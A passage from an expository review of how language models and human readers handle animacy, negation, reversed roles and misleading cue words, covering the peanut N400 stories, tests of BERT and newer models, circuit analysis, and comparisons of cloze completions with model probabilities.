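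They conclude that models adapt to living objects, though less well than people do. The comparison with people depends on whether a gap is statistically significant, which is an awkward standard because recordings of brain activity are noisy, whereas a model's surprisal for a given text is the same every time. A small gap may therefore be significant in a model but go undetected in recordings from 24 people. English speakers also kept showing a difference between "pepper" and "uncle" at the start of a sentence, so a small remaining gap in a model isn't necessarily unlike human behaviour.

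### Copying and word association

A model could also produce many of these results without representing the oar or the peanut as alive, for example by copying earlier words. Next-word models contain components called induction heads, which raise the probability of a word that has already appeared in a similar position. Suppose a model gives "sailor" a probability of 1 in 1,000 at the first mention and "oar" 1 in 100,000 (both figures are invented). Their surprisals are 10.0 and 16.6 bits. If copying later gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever noun the story has used, both surprisals fall to 0.15 bits, and the gap closes without the model using animacy.

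Association with other words in the story can explain the context experiment, but copying can't, because neither adjective has appeared before. Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, tested association on the original Dutch stories without processing sentences. They averaged the fixed vectors of all the words before the critical one and measured the cosine distance from this average to "in love" and to "salted".

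An invented example shows how this can work. Each word gets two numbers, one for food and one for romance and merriment. "Peanut" and "salted" are (1, 0), "in love", "smile", "girl", "crazy" and the other lively words are (0, 1), and every other word is (0, 0). After "The peanut was", the average points in the same direction as "salted". In the English version of the full story, "peanut" occurs five times before the critical word and lively words occur nine times. The average then points in the direction (5, 9), so its cosine is 0.87 with "in love" and 0.49 with "salted".

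Michaelov and colleagues found the same reversal in two of the three sets of real vectors they tried. "Salted" and its counterparts in other stories were closer to the context when it was only the last sentence, but "in love" and its counterparts were closer when it was the whole story. In the third set, the whole story weakened the usual preference for "salted" and its counterparts, but the reversal was not significant.

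Hanna and colleagues mention this result as an example of a model relying on the context and ignoring the object. More precisely, the average includes the word "peanut" but contains no information about who did what. The average would be the same if the woman were singing and the peanut were lying in a bowl.

Michaelov and colleagues also tested six Dutch language models, including the masked models BERTje and RobBERT. The story removed the preference for the ordinary description in all six, but only two, both versions of GPT-2, significantly reversed it. This is weak evidence that masked models interpret the peanut differently from GPT-2. The masked models received only the text before the critical word, which suits them badly, and RobBERT's reversal was significant before correction for the number of tests.

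The averaging result weakens the second inference, from fillers to how the model interprets "peanut", because a preference for "in love" doesn't require representing a living peanut. It weakens the human evidence too, because if averaged word vectors reproduce the N400 pattern, that pattern doesn't show that listeners had built a mental model of the scene. Van Berkum (2008) argued that a story's effects on the N400 can't simply be reduced to word associations, and used the peanut as an illustration. The other experiments cited there may well support that claim, but the peanut stories no longer do so by themselves. Listeners' reports of cartoon characters are better evidence of what they imagined, though they don't show when the listeners imagined it.

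A better test would use similar words in two stories but make the peanut alive in only one. In the first, a peanut could sing about a girl while a woman watches. In the second, a woman could sing about a boy while eating peanuts. Both would end with "The peanut was ____". Averaged vectors would favour "in love" in both stories, but a model that keeps track of the peanut should switch to "salted" in the second.

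### One verb instead of a story

Hanna and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of context by cutting it to a single verb, as in "The chair spoke and began to". They sampled 10,000 such prompts from combinations of 181 nouns for objects, 191 verbs that imply a living subject, and four sentence patterns. The next word should be a verb in two of the patterns ("and began to", "and started to") and an adjective in the other two ("and was very", "and became very").

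They compared the model's next-word distribution for each prompt with two references. The human reference replaces the object with a word such as "man" or "child" and drops the extra verb, as in "The man began to". The object reference keeps the object and drops the same verb, as in "The chair began to". If "spoke" makes the model treat the chair as alive, the distribution should move away from the object reference and towards the human one.

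The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(A, O), which Scott and colleagues also used. A stands for the human reference and O for the test prompt. The divergence averages log(A(w) / O(w)) over the possible next words w, weighted by A(w), so it grows when words that are likely after a human subject have low probability after the test prompt. Suppose only "talk" and "creak" can come next, with these invented probabilities.

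| | talk | creak |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference ("The man began to") | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Test prompt ("The chair spoke and began to") | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Object reference ("The chair began to") | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Using natural logarithms, which give the result in units called nats, the divergence of the test prompt from the human reference is

0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.19

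For the object reference it is

0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.9) = 1.664 − 0.301 = 1.36

The verb "spoke" therefore removes most of the divergence from human subjects. The test prompt's divergence is 0.37 when A is the object reference, so the prompt is closer to the human reference by this measure.

In all ten models, adding the verb moved the predictions towards those for a human. The predictions ended up closer to the human reference than to the object reference in the OPT models and, only slightly, in the LLaMA models. The effect was stronger in the patterns that call for a verb. It was also somewhat stronger for mental or social verbs such as "marry" than for physical ones such as "dance", perhaps because writers more often use physical verbs metaphorically.

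The prompts with the lowest and highest divergences differ greatly. These are the top fillers for four of them. Where the model predicted only the beginning of a word, the rest has been added.

| Rank out of 10,000 | Prompt | Leading fillers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The kilt commented and started to | walk, get, move, laugh, say |
| 10,000 | The telephone sighed and began to | ring, vibrate, buzz, speak, be |
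| 3 | The cart noticed and was very | angry, upset, excited, interested, nervous |
| 9,994 | The dime retired and was very | rare, valuable, scarce, popular, collectible |

The fillers for the kilt fit a person, and most of those for the telephone are things telephones normally do. But "the kilt commented" could refer to a man wearing a kilt, by the same reference transfer that one of Nieuwland and Van Berkum's listeners reported. People who wear kilts also walk and laugh, so the fillers can't show whether "the kilt" means a living garment or its wearer.

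The telephone's high divergence isn't clearly a failure either. A writer might describe the faint noise before a ring as a sigh, and a living telephone in a cartoon would probably still ring. We can't tell what the right divergence would be, because Hanna and colleagues collected no human data for these prompts, which they list as a limitation. Human completions for the same 10,000 prompts, or even a few hundred of them, would be a better reference than sentences about a man or a child, because they would show how people continue a sentence about a chair that has just spoken.

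Another weakness of the human reference is that it lacks the extra verb. The next-word predictions for "The man sighed and began to" would also differ from those for "The man began to", although the man is alive in both. Some of the divergence for "sighed" may therefore come from what usually follows a sigh. Adding the verb to the human reference would remove this difference.

A divergence that falls between the two references also has more than one explanation. In the invented example, a model that gave the human reading a weight of 4/7 and the object reading 3/7 would produce exactly the test prompt's probabilities. A model that treated the chair as definitely alive, but gave a fairly high probability to a living chair creaking, could also produce them. As with "boat" and "teller", the distribution over fillers doesn't determine the probability of each reading.

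The shorter prompts don't remove the problem of association. Hanna and colleagues found large differences between nouns, so the noun did affect the models' predictions. If a model had ignored "chair" and continued "spoke and began to" as usual, it would have predicted words that suit people and come very close to the human reference, but its results would have been similar for every noun. People's ratings of how concrete or lifelike the nouns were did not explain the differences. The association between "telephone" and "ring" may still be enough to explain how the noun affected the predictions.

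In a harder version, the verb comes first, as in "After it spoke, the chair began to", so the last four words are the same as in the object reference. In every model, the predictions were no longer closer to the human reference than to the object reference, but they were still closer to the human reference than predictions made without the verb. This shows that the effect doesn't depend entirely on the phrase "spoke and began to". It is less clear how much weaker the effect should be in this version, because "it" suggests a human less strongly than "he" or "she" and could refer to something other than the chair.

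### Newer models

In *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models*, Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto (2024) repeated the story experiments with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and five models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They asked the models to rate surprise from 0 to 30 because probabilities aren't available for some of them. The ratings followed the human pattern, with a large gap between objects and people at the first mention and a smaller one later. Again, only the largest models had no significant gap at the third mention.

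These ratings are less comparable with the N400 than surprisal is. The model rated how surprising the story was, rather than a single word in it, and could read the whole sentence before answering. A rating can also reflect knowledge of what people find odd. The ratings are evidence that a model can judge these stories much as people would, but only indirect evidence of how it processed "apple pie" when the story first described the apple pie confiding in someone.

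Michaelov's later work suggests that association still strongly influenced the probabilities assigned by more recent models. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 models that had not been trained to follow instructions, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo. They compared unlikely events with impossible ones. For example, an explorer is unlikely to give a car a parking ticket and a brake can't give one, but "brake" is related to cars and "explorer" is not. On pairs like this, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

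All the impossible sentences in that study put a lifeless thing in a role that needs a living one, so the result bears directly on the peanut stories, where the word that fits a living peanut is also the word most closely related to the story. When Michaelov and colleagues set animacy against association, the models often preferred the related word even though it made the sentence impossible. They did better when the impossible word was unrelated to the context or the possible event was typical, so the errors don't show that they lacked the information that brakes are lifeless. But a high probability for "in love" is poor evidence that a model construes the peanut as alive when association favours the same answer.

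People are influenced in the same way. Michaelov and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment with a passage about someone who visits an art museum and waits in a long ____. Neither "painting" nor "toothbrush" makes sense there, but "painting" produced the smaller N400. A reduced N400 for "in love" could also be partly a response to the story's topic.

How closely models match people also varies with the task and model. In *Beyond Binary Animacy*, Li, Cong and Francis compared how people and models choose between active and passive relative clauses, which depends partly on whether a noun refers to something living. DistilGPT-2, a small next-word model, came closest to people's preferences, while BERT and GPT-Neo had rigid preferences that differed from people's.

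### Animacy inside the models

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model's predictions depend on an internal distinction between living and lifeless things. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for such a distinction in GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 by searching for a circuit, a limited set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. The largest model they tested has about 4 billion parameters.

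Punzo and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". "Examined" requires a person, and "blinded" was meant to require a lifeless cause. For each sentence, they averaged the model's pre-softmax scores for some 400 to 450 nouns for people and subtracted the average for a similar number of nouns for lifeless things. A model succeeded on a pair if the result was positive for the first sentence and negative for the second. The four models succeeded on 45% to 50% of 9,532 pairs, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers then studied each model only on the pairs where it had succeeded.

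To test a set of connections, they ran the model on the "blinded" sentence but replaced the activity in those connections with the activity from the "examined" sentence. They called the share of the difference that this restored the faithfulness of the circuit:

faithfulness = (patched score − "blinded" score) / ("examined" score − "blinded" score)

If the scores were 2 for "examined", −1 for "blinded" and 1.55 after the replacement (all invented), faithfulness would be 2.55 / 3, or 0.85. Qwen 3 reached this level with 1.74% of its connections, and the other models needed between 7% and 13%. Removing the 20 most important connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model, whereas removing other groups of 20 reduced it far less. The difference between the two kinds of verb was present in the earliest layer, and later layers turned it into a preference for one kind of noun.

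The circuits only partly transferred to other material. Most still worked when Punzo and colleagues used new sentences or replaced common nouns with names. When both changed, the circuits were correct in 5% to 52% of cases, compared with 84% to 94% for the complete models. The models must therefore also rely on other components, and the circuits are not a general mechanism for animacy.

This is causal evidence for part of the second inference, because changing an internal state changes whether the model predicts a person or a thing. But the noun hasn't appeared yet when the model makes its prediction. The circuit concerns what kind of noun a verb calls for, which is closer to the masked machine sentences than to the peanut. Punzo and colleagues did not test personified objects and say their results don't establish that the same computation handles them.

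A researcher could apply the same technique to the peanut by taking a model's activation at "peanut" late in the love story, inserting it at "peanut" in "The peanut was ____", and checking whether "in love" becomes more likely relative to "salted". Since an activation also carries information about the words before it, the test would need a second story in which someone else is in love and the peanut is only a snack. If the activation from the first story raised the probability of "in love" much more than the activation from the second, the topic of the story could not explain the difference.

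## Negation, reversed roles and misleading cue words

The peanut stories don't show whether a model tracks who is in love or only what the story is about. Shorter sentences can test this, because adding "not" or swapping two nouns can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing its topic. A model that relies on topic will keep predicting the same words. Ettinger ran two tests of this kind on BERT in 2019, and a third that requires an inference from one sentence to the next.

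### Three tests for BERT

All three tests reuse sentences from experiments on people. In one of the first set's 34 items, a man complains that he can't get the red colour off his face after a kiss, and asks the woman to stop wearing that ____. Across the set, the expected words, here "lipstick", have an average cloze probability of 0.74, while alternatives such as "mascara" and "bracelet" are close to zero. However, N400 responses suggested that people partly expected words from the right category, such as "mascara".

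The second set has 88 sentences about who did what to whom. "Served" is a good ending for "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ____", but a strange one if the customer and the waitress swap places. On average, the cloze probability of a completion was 0.233 higher in the order that suited it. The N400 was about the same in both orders.

The third set has 72 simple sentences such as "A robin is a ____" and "A robin is not a ____", with "bird" and "tree" as the options. Answers are judged by whether they make the sentence true, not by what people wrote. In the original experiment, the N400 was smaller for "bird" than for "tree" in both sentences, although "bird" makes the second one false.

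The table gives percentages for the smaller BERT, then the larger one. For the last row, Ettinger compared the expected word with the two alternatives (first set), the same word in the two orders (second set), and the true word with the false one (third set).

| Measure | Inference | Roles | Category, affirmative | Category, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected word is the top filler | 23.5 / 35.3 | 14.8 / 13.6 | 38.9 / 44.4 | – |
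| Expected word is in the top five | 52.9 / 52.9 | 27.3 / 37.5 | 100 / 100 | – |
| Better option has higher probability | 73.5 / 79.4 | 75.0 / 86.4 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |

When the sentence contained "not", both versions of BERT always gave the false word the higher probability. In the test of reversed roles, their probabilities differed in the right direction in 75.0% and 86.4% of cases, but often only slightly. When Ettinger required a difference of more than 0.01, those figures fell to 31.8% and 43.2%.

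The wrong fillers often look sensible. In one two-sentence item, a man wants to cut lumber for shelves, then asks to borrow something from his neighbour. The larger BERT predicts "car", "house" and "room". People borrow cars, so the list would look fine to anyone who saw only the second sentence.

Ignored negation is a problem for any study that uses predicted fillers to determine how a model interprets a word. Take the invented sentence "There was no river near the bank, so he waited there for the ____". A reader will conclude that the bank handles money. A model that responds to "river" but not "no" may predict "boat", and a researcher would then infer that it interpreted "bank" as a riverbank, which the sentence rules out. Ignoring negation could also explain why the sentence denying that language models think has a high AnthroScore.

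### Insensitive models and insensitive measures

A low score can reflect the measure as well as the model. The larger BERT gives "served" a probability 0.6 lower when the waitress and the customer are in the wrong order, so its predictions are sensitive to the swap. A comparison of top fillers misses this because "served" ranks first in both orders.

The 14.8% is also less damning than it sounds, because people don't agree on these sentences either. Ettinger sorted them into four groups by the cloze probability of the most common completion, with upper limits of 0.17, 0.23, 0.33 and 0.77. The published percentages imply groups of 25, 23, 23 and 17 sentences. One person's chance of giving the most common answer is simply its cloze probability, so an average person would score somewhere between 17% and 34%. (A model that knew the human distribution could still score 100% by always choosing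 the favourite.)

The 0% on negated sentences has a different weakness. Writers deny things that a reader might believe, and nobody believes that a robin is a tree, so there is little reason to expect a good predictor of text to prefer "tree" after "A robin is not a". The change in the odds is more informative, as with "boat" and "teller". The following probabilities are invented.

| Sentence | bird | tree | Odds |
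|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a ____ | 0.60 | 0.002 | 300 to 1 |
| A robin is not a ____ | 0.10 | 0.010 | 10 to 1 |

This model would fail Ettinger's test, although "not" has cut the odds by a factor of 30.

BERT did much better on a few natural negated sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ____", where "easy" is true and "difficult" is false. The smaller version gave the true word a higher probability than the false one in 87.5% of them, and the larger version did so in 100%. On less natural negated sentences, both scored 0% again. This extra set has only 16 items. Ettinger suspects that BERT succeeded on the natural sentences because such statements are common in its training text.

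People's early responses can neglect roles too, without any lasting misunderstanding. Nakamura, Momma and colleagues (2024), in *Task and Timing Effects in Argument Role Sensitivity*, note that in most studies where the N400 was insensitive to a role reversal, the same people reliably judged the sentence implausible. *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* gives two possible explanations for this insensitivity in sentences like "The hearty meals were devouring". People may not use roles quickly enough to predict the verb, or the N400 may reflect associations between words rather than predictions from the whole sentence.

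Replacing one noun with a different one does change the N400. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) uses this replacement as a control. It immediately affects people's verb predictions, while swapping the two nouns does not.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the effect of timing with two-word Japanese sentences, in which a case marker shows whether a bee stings or gets stung. The N400 again didn't depend on roles when the verb came quickly, but it did after a longer pause. People who had to say a verb themselves in the same short time also clearly took roles into account. So roles affect quick completions much more than early brain responses. Nakamura and colleagues propose that people first think of verbs regardless of roles and then reject the unsuitable ones, and that they reject them faster when they have to speak.

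Lee (2025), in *Context-Driven Expectations in Real-Time Sentence Processing*, places the errors even later, arguing that people represent the context well and make mistakes mostly when they have to fit a new word into it without having had strong expectations. On either account, a model's output can resemble the N400 on these sentences without resembling readers' final understanding.

### Larger sets and tighter controls

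Ettinger's test sets are small. In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) calculated that these sets had little chance of detecting a real difference between the two best models (the statistical power was 0.26 for roles and 0.01 for negation). They built new sets of about 1,500 sentences, partly with GPT-3, and tested 22 models. The larger BERT had the expected word among its top five predictions for 21.5% of the new role sentences, compared with 37.5% of Ettinger's.

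Much of that drop may be due to the new sentences. Two people who completed 100 of them gave the target word only 10% of the time and hardly agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.07). GPT-3, which wrote the sentences, had the target among its top five predictions for only 24.6% of them. A person who writes a sentence with many possible endings might not guess the chosen one later either, so this result is less striking than Shivagunde and colleagues find it.

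One measure of sensitivity to negation is how often the top filler changes when "not" is added. For the smaller BERT, it changed in 16.7% of the original pairs (three of 18), but in 53.5% of pairs in one new set and 35.9% in the other. The higher scores are evidence that the model is not completely insensitive to negation. However, this measure counts all changes equally, so a change from "robin" to "bird" counts as much as one from "bird" to "tree". Measuring whether the negated sentence is true can have the opposite problem, giving a model credit when its filler doesn't change. *Life after BERT* (2022) reports that a version of ALBERT, a model related to BERT, got 27.8% of negated sentences right, mainly because its fillers were already wrong without "not". For example, its top filler for what an ant is was "vegetable", and it kept that filler when "not" was added, which made the negated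 sentence true.

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added negation to tens of thousands of factual statements with a word left blank. In the largest group, about 20,000 facts, the larger BERT model's top prediction for the blank stayed the same 45% of the time. For example, it predicts "fly" for both "Birds can ____" and "Birds cannot ____". If the published log-probabilities use natural logarithms, negation raises the probability of "fly" from about 0.61 to 0.74.

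They also trained a new BERT on an artificial language with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. It memorised 90% of them but got only 20% of the new ones right. When they then trained it to label sentences as true or false, it reached 100% accuracy. This suggests that the network can learn negation, but that training it to predict masked words does little to teach it.

*The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2024) provides the best-controlled test of masked models, using items that don't depend on facts about the world. One item reads "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ____." The test uses only items where the model's top filler for the blank repeats the verb from the first sentence, here "smoke". Negating either sentence then rules that verb out. Negating both makes it natural again, and adding "very" should make no difference.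 The table shows how often the top filler changed from the repeated verb to another word.

| Change | Desired result | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger | RoBERTa, smaller | RoBERTa, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doesn't like to smoke" | High | 1.2% | 16.5% | 66.9% | 82.8% |
| "isn't happy to" | High | 3.6% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| Both negated | Low | 1.5% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 43.5% |
| "very happy to" | Low | 25.5% | 42.9% | 23.3% | 26.0% |

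The smaller BERT's predictions change more with "very" than with "not". The larger BERT's predictions seem to change with "isn't", but they change almost as often with "very", so any extra word may have the same effect. Only the larger RoBERTa comes close to passing, but it still predicted the forbidden verb in 17% of cases with the first change and 35% with the second.

A further control strengthens the result for the larger RoBERTa. When the same name appeared in both sentences, "doesn't like to" changed the top filler in 64.1% of cases. When the second sentence was about someone else, whose tastes were unknown, the figure fell to 1.9% or 10.8%, depending on whether the two names had the same gender. RoBERTa's fillers therefore depended on who disliked the activity, so the presence of "not" alone can't explain the changes.

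### Related words as cues

Neglecting "not" matters more if a single nearby word can also change the prediction. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, measured this effect. In people, semantic priming means that they respond faster to "pilot" after "airplane" than after an unrelated word such as "table". Misra and colleagues put each cue in front of a sentence, as in "airplane. I wanted to become a ____", and compared BERT's surprisal at the target word:

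F = surprisal(target | unrelated cue, sentence) − surprisal(target | related cue, sentence)

F is in bits, so a value of 1 means "pilot" is twice as probable after "airplane" as after "table". A negative value means the related cue makes "pilot" less probable.

They used 2,112 targets with related and unrelated cues from a large study of human priming. Each target appeared in ten story sentences, chosen to range from weakly to strongly constraining, and in a neutral sentence about "the last word of this sentence". They defined constraint as the probability of the most likely filler when no cue was present, averaged over the two sizes of BERT.

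Related cues raised the target's probability most in the neutral sentence, and the effect shrank as constraint increased. This is partly a ceiling effect, because a probability can't exceed 1. If "pilot" already has a probability of 0.8 after the unrelated cue, F can't exceed 0.32 bits, whereas at 0.01 it could reach 6.6 bits. The ceiling doesn't explain why F was often negative in strongly constraining sentences.

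With "meteorite" in front of a sentence about cooking eggs, ____ and toast, the larger BERT gives "bacon" a probability of 0.78. With "pork" in front, "bacon" drops out of the top five predictions, ranking below "cheese", which has a probability of 0.03. In another example, the cue "drawing" lowers the probability of "painting" from 0.79 to 0.10, and the model predicts "drawing" itself instead. Misra and colleagues use the term "distraction" for cases like these, where a related cue makes the target less probable. They also applied a stricter test, which counts a related cue as helpful only if the target becomes more probable than with no cue. On this test, single-word cues helped the smaller BERT in fewer than half of cases once constraint, or how strongly the sentence itself predicts a particular word, passed about 0.7.

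In the neutral sentence, synonyms, members of the same category and antonyms had the largest effects. "Shallow" can thus make its opposite, "deep", more likely. For ambiguous words, this is a concern mainly in weakly constraining sentences, where "river" earlier in a text could directly make "boat" more likely, regardless of how the model interprets "bank".

Misra and colleagues also found 72 targets whose sense in the sentence differed from the sense related to the cue. They replaced the sentences where they could and discarded 28 items. Those mismatches would have been useful for a study of ambiguity, because they could show whether "river" still makes "bank" more likely in a sentence about loans.

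Kassner and Schütze added misleading cue words, which they call misprimes, to facts that the larger BERT had got right without a cue. With "Talk?" in front of "Birds can ____", the model predicts "talk". The results below are for the largest group, 7,034 facts, and use "Munich is located in ____" as the example.

| Cue | Example | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| A random word | Dinosaurs? | 22.1% |
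| The answer to a similar question | Somalia? | 48.3% |
| One of BERT's own weaker guesses | Prussia? | 59.9% |
| The same, 20 sentences earlier | Prussia? | 41.2% |

The third row is the hardest case because BERT already rated those words fairly plausible. Kassner and Schütze assume that people would ignore the cue, and people answering a question about Munich surely would. But BERT's task is to predict the missing word in a text, and in ordinary text a one-word question often comes just before an answer that repeats the word. Copying "talk" may therefore be a reasonable prediction, even though it is a bad answer to a question about birds.

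### What newer models still get wrong

Most of the recent repetitions use next-word models. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models released between 2023 and 2025 on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". Given two possible answers, the models chose the right one for 92–97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. Guessing would get 50%.

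They also measured sensitivity by the change in odds. A model passed on a pair if negation raised the probability of the right answer to the negated prompt relative to the other answer, even if the wrong answer remained more probable. By this measure, the same models passed on 95–98% of pairs. Any rise counted, however small, so this result doesn't show that negation had a large effect. But it does rule out the conclusion, suggested by accuracy alone, that the models ignore "not".

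Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated concept, such as "bird" after "fly". Blocking this attention raised accuracy on negated prompts to 64–69%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best starting layer for each model. Still, the experiment shows that a model can represent negation internally and then predict a word that doesn't reflect it.

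Commercial models make similar errors. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37–71% of cases. The figure was about 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models did this more often when they were more confident of the original answer. People might also think such an odd question was a mistake and answer "Madrid", so human answers would help to show how many of the repeated answers come from a failure to process "not".

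The newer evidence on roles concerns sentence representations. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that roles influenced these representations less in four language models than in people. Some attention heads nevertheless captured roles reliably, so a test based on overall similarity between sentences would underestimate the role information these models capture. The 2025 results on parking tickets and brakes showed that misleading associations persist too.

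Further training can help masked models handle negation. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) gave BERT and RoBERTa further training that included predicting the polarity of the next sentence. Both models then beat their standard versions on nine negation benchmarks. On CondaQA, a large set of questions, scores rose by 1.8% to 9.1%.

ModernBERT, an updated BERT trained on 2 trillion tokens, seems to have no published results on Ettinger's sentences or on Kletz and colleagues' test. That test would need little change, since it requires only a mask at the end of a sentence. The older models' scores are a poor guide to how ModernBERT would do, because the larger RoBERTa already does far better than BERT with much the same architecture.

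The same gap exists for models that generate text by filling masks. The best known is LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) explains that LLaDA is trained to restore randomly masked tokens from the text on both sides, and that it matches a LLaMA model of similar size on a range of standard tasks. LLaDA is also good at completing a poem in reverse order, but that is a different skill from tracking who served whom.

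Anyone who tests the negation and role sentences on such a model will have to choose how many masks to add to each prompt. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) notes that this number can itself strongly suggest the answer, and therefore tests only one-token answers. After "A robin is not a", for example, one mask allows only a single token, while five leave room for "bird that sings at night".

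## Human sentence completions compared with model probabilities

Ettinger's tests of BERT used fewer than 200 sentences. Cloze norms, which are published collections of human sentence completions, allow much larger comparisons. A collection that Peelle and colleagues published in 2020 has 3,085 English sentence beginnings, nearly all seven to ten words long, with at least 100 answers to each.

*Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) compared these answers with the predictions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and the Pythia family of next-word models. Jacobs and Grobol studied the Pythia models again in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*. The table shows the leading completions of "He hated bees and feared encountering a ____".

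| Rank | People | Pythia, 160 million | Pythia, 2.8 billion | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hive | swarm | swarm | bee | swarm |
| 2 | swarm | bee | bee | swarm | bee |
| 3 | bee | new | h | hive | hive |
| 4 | nest | pest | was | black | sting |
| 5 | wasp | h | colony | bad | spider |

The entries "h" and "was" are pieces of words, probably "hive" and "wasp". The models' predictions largely match people's answers about what sort of thing the man fears, but no model ranks "hive", the most common human answer, first.

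### How closely the probabilities match

For each word that people gave to complete a sentence, Jacobs and Grobol compared the share of people who gave it with the model's probability for it. The best match came from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on text without duplicate documents. Its probabilities had a correlation of 0.49 with the human shares, so they accounted for about 24% of the variation in those shares. On average, its probabilities matched the human shares reasonably well for words that everyone gave and for words that only one person in 100 gave. They were too low for words between these extremes, such as about 0.25 for words that three in four people gave.

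Scoring whole words would widen this gap. When the model's vocabulary splits an answer into pieces, Jacobs and Grobol count only the first piece, such as "h" for "hive", and a word can't be more probable than its first piece.

Even a perfect predictor of text could produce the low probabilities they describe as miscalibration, because the people and the models had different tasks. People mostly gave a word that finishes the sentence, whereas the next word in a text can also be an adjective such as "new" or "black", followed by a noun. Suppose a model gives 0.25 to people's favourite noun and 0.60 to words that can't end the sentence (both figures are invented). The noun then has 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63, of the probability given to words that can end it.

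Jacobs and Grobol partly allowed for this by dividing each model probability by the total for all the answers people gave to the same sentence. After this adjustment, the model gave too little probability to rare answers and perhaps slightly too much to the most common ones. This suggests that the model's original probabilities for popular answers were too low partly because it gave some probability to words that nobody wrote. Estimating human probabilities by counting answers also exaggerates the shortfall for rare answers. If one person in 100 happens to write a word, its estimated probability is 0.01 even if its real probability is 0.001.

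Larger Pythia models generally matched people better, but the gains slowed, and no model in the 2024 study reached a rank correlation of 0.5. Size may help because larger models depend less on short sequences of words. To measure this, Jacobs and Grobol also scored possible next words using counts of sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia. The rank correlation between these scores and Pythia's probabilities fell from 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. The correlation between the scores and people's completions was only 0.18.

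Model size made much less difference to which words appeared in similar sentences. For each word, Jacobs and Grobol listed the 20 words that completed the most similar sentences, making one list from human completions and another from a model's. For "bee", the five closest words in the human completions were "moth", "mosquito", "spider", "bug" and "bird". The largest model's five were the same, except that "insect" replaced "bird". On average, the human and model lists shared about 13 of their 20 words, whether the model had 70 million parameters or 2.8 billion. Because both lists relied on embeddings from the largest Pythia model, the overlap shows that people and models use words in similar sentences, but not that people represent bees and moths as the model does.

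### A masked model at the end of a sentence

RoBERTa, the only masked model in these comparisons, assigned too little probability to human answers, as the next-word models did. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the mismatch doesn't depend on whether a model learned to predict hidden words or next words. There is less evidence about masked models than this conclusion suggests, because the more detailed analyses cover only Pythia. In one of them, the Pythia model with 160 million parameters ranked the most common human answer first in only 28% of cases.

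Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, used the same norms to compare GPT-2, RoBERTa and a Pythia model of similar size. Pythia had the highest rank correlation with the human answers, at 0.45, and RoBERTa had the lowest. The researchers obtained RoBERTa's predictions by adding a mask to the end of each unfinished sentence, which they acknowledge differs slightly from how RoBERTa was trained.

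RoBERTa's probabilities match people's least well, but its fillers can look more like human answers than the other models' do. All five of its fillers for the bee sentence could end it, while GPT-2's include "black" and "bad". For a sentence about Easter Island that breaks off after "suffering from the effects of", RoBERTa's top fillers are "deforestation", "pollution" and "erosion", whereas Pythia's are "the", "a" and "climate". This is to be expected, because a masked model treats the end of the text as part of the context.

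Buxó-Lugo and colleagues note that the models differ in their training data and architecture as well as their training task, so RoBERTa's lower correlation doesn't show that predicting hidden words is a worse way to learn human expectations. The comparison also doesn't test RoBERTa as it is usually used, with text on both sides of the gap. That would require people to fill gaps in sentences like "The ____ at the bank was slow".

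The two next-word models resemble each other far more than either resembles people. GPT-2's probabilities correlated with Pythia's at 0.92, while Pythia's correlated with the human answers at 0.43 on the same measure. Chance variation among 100 answers explains some of the difference. Splitting the people into two groups and correlating their answers would show how high a correlation any model could be expected to reach.

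### Predicting how long people read

Researchers also use completions to predict how long readers spend on a word, on the assumption that expected words are easier to read. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) tested whether GPT-2's surprisal predicts reading times better than surprisal calculated from human completions. In one of the three collections of English texts they used, the same word follows contexts that make it more or less expected, such as "glasses" after a mention of terrible eyesight or an adamant mother. On average, 91% of people predicted the word in the most helpful contexts and 1% in the least helpful.

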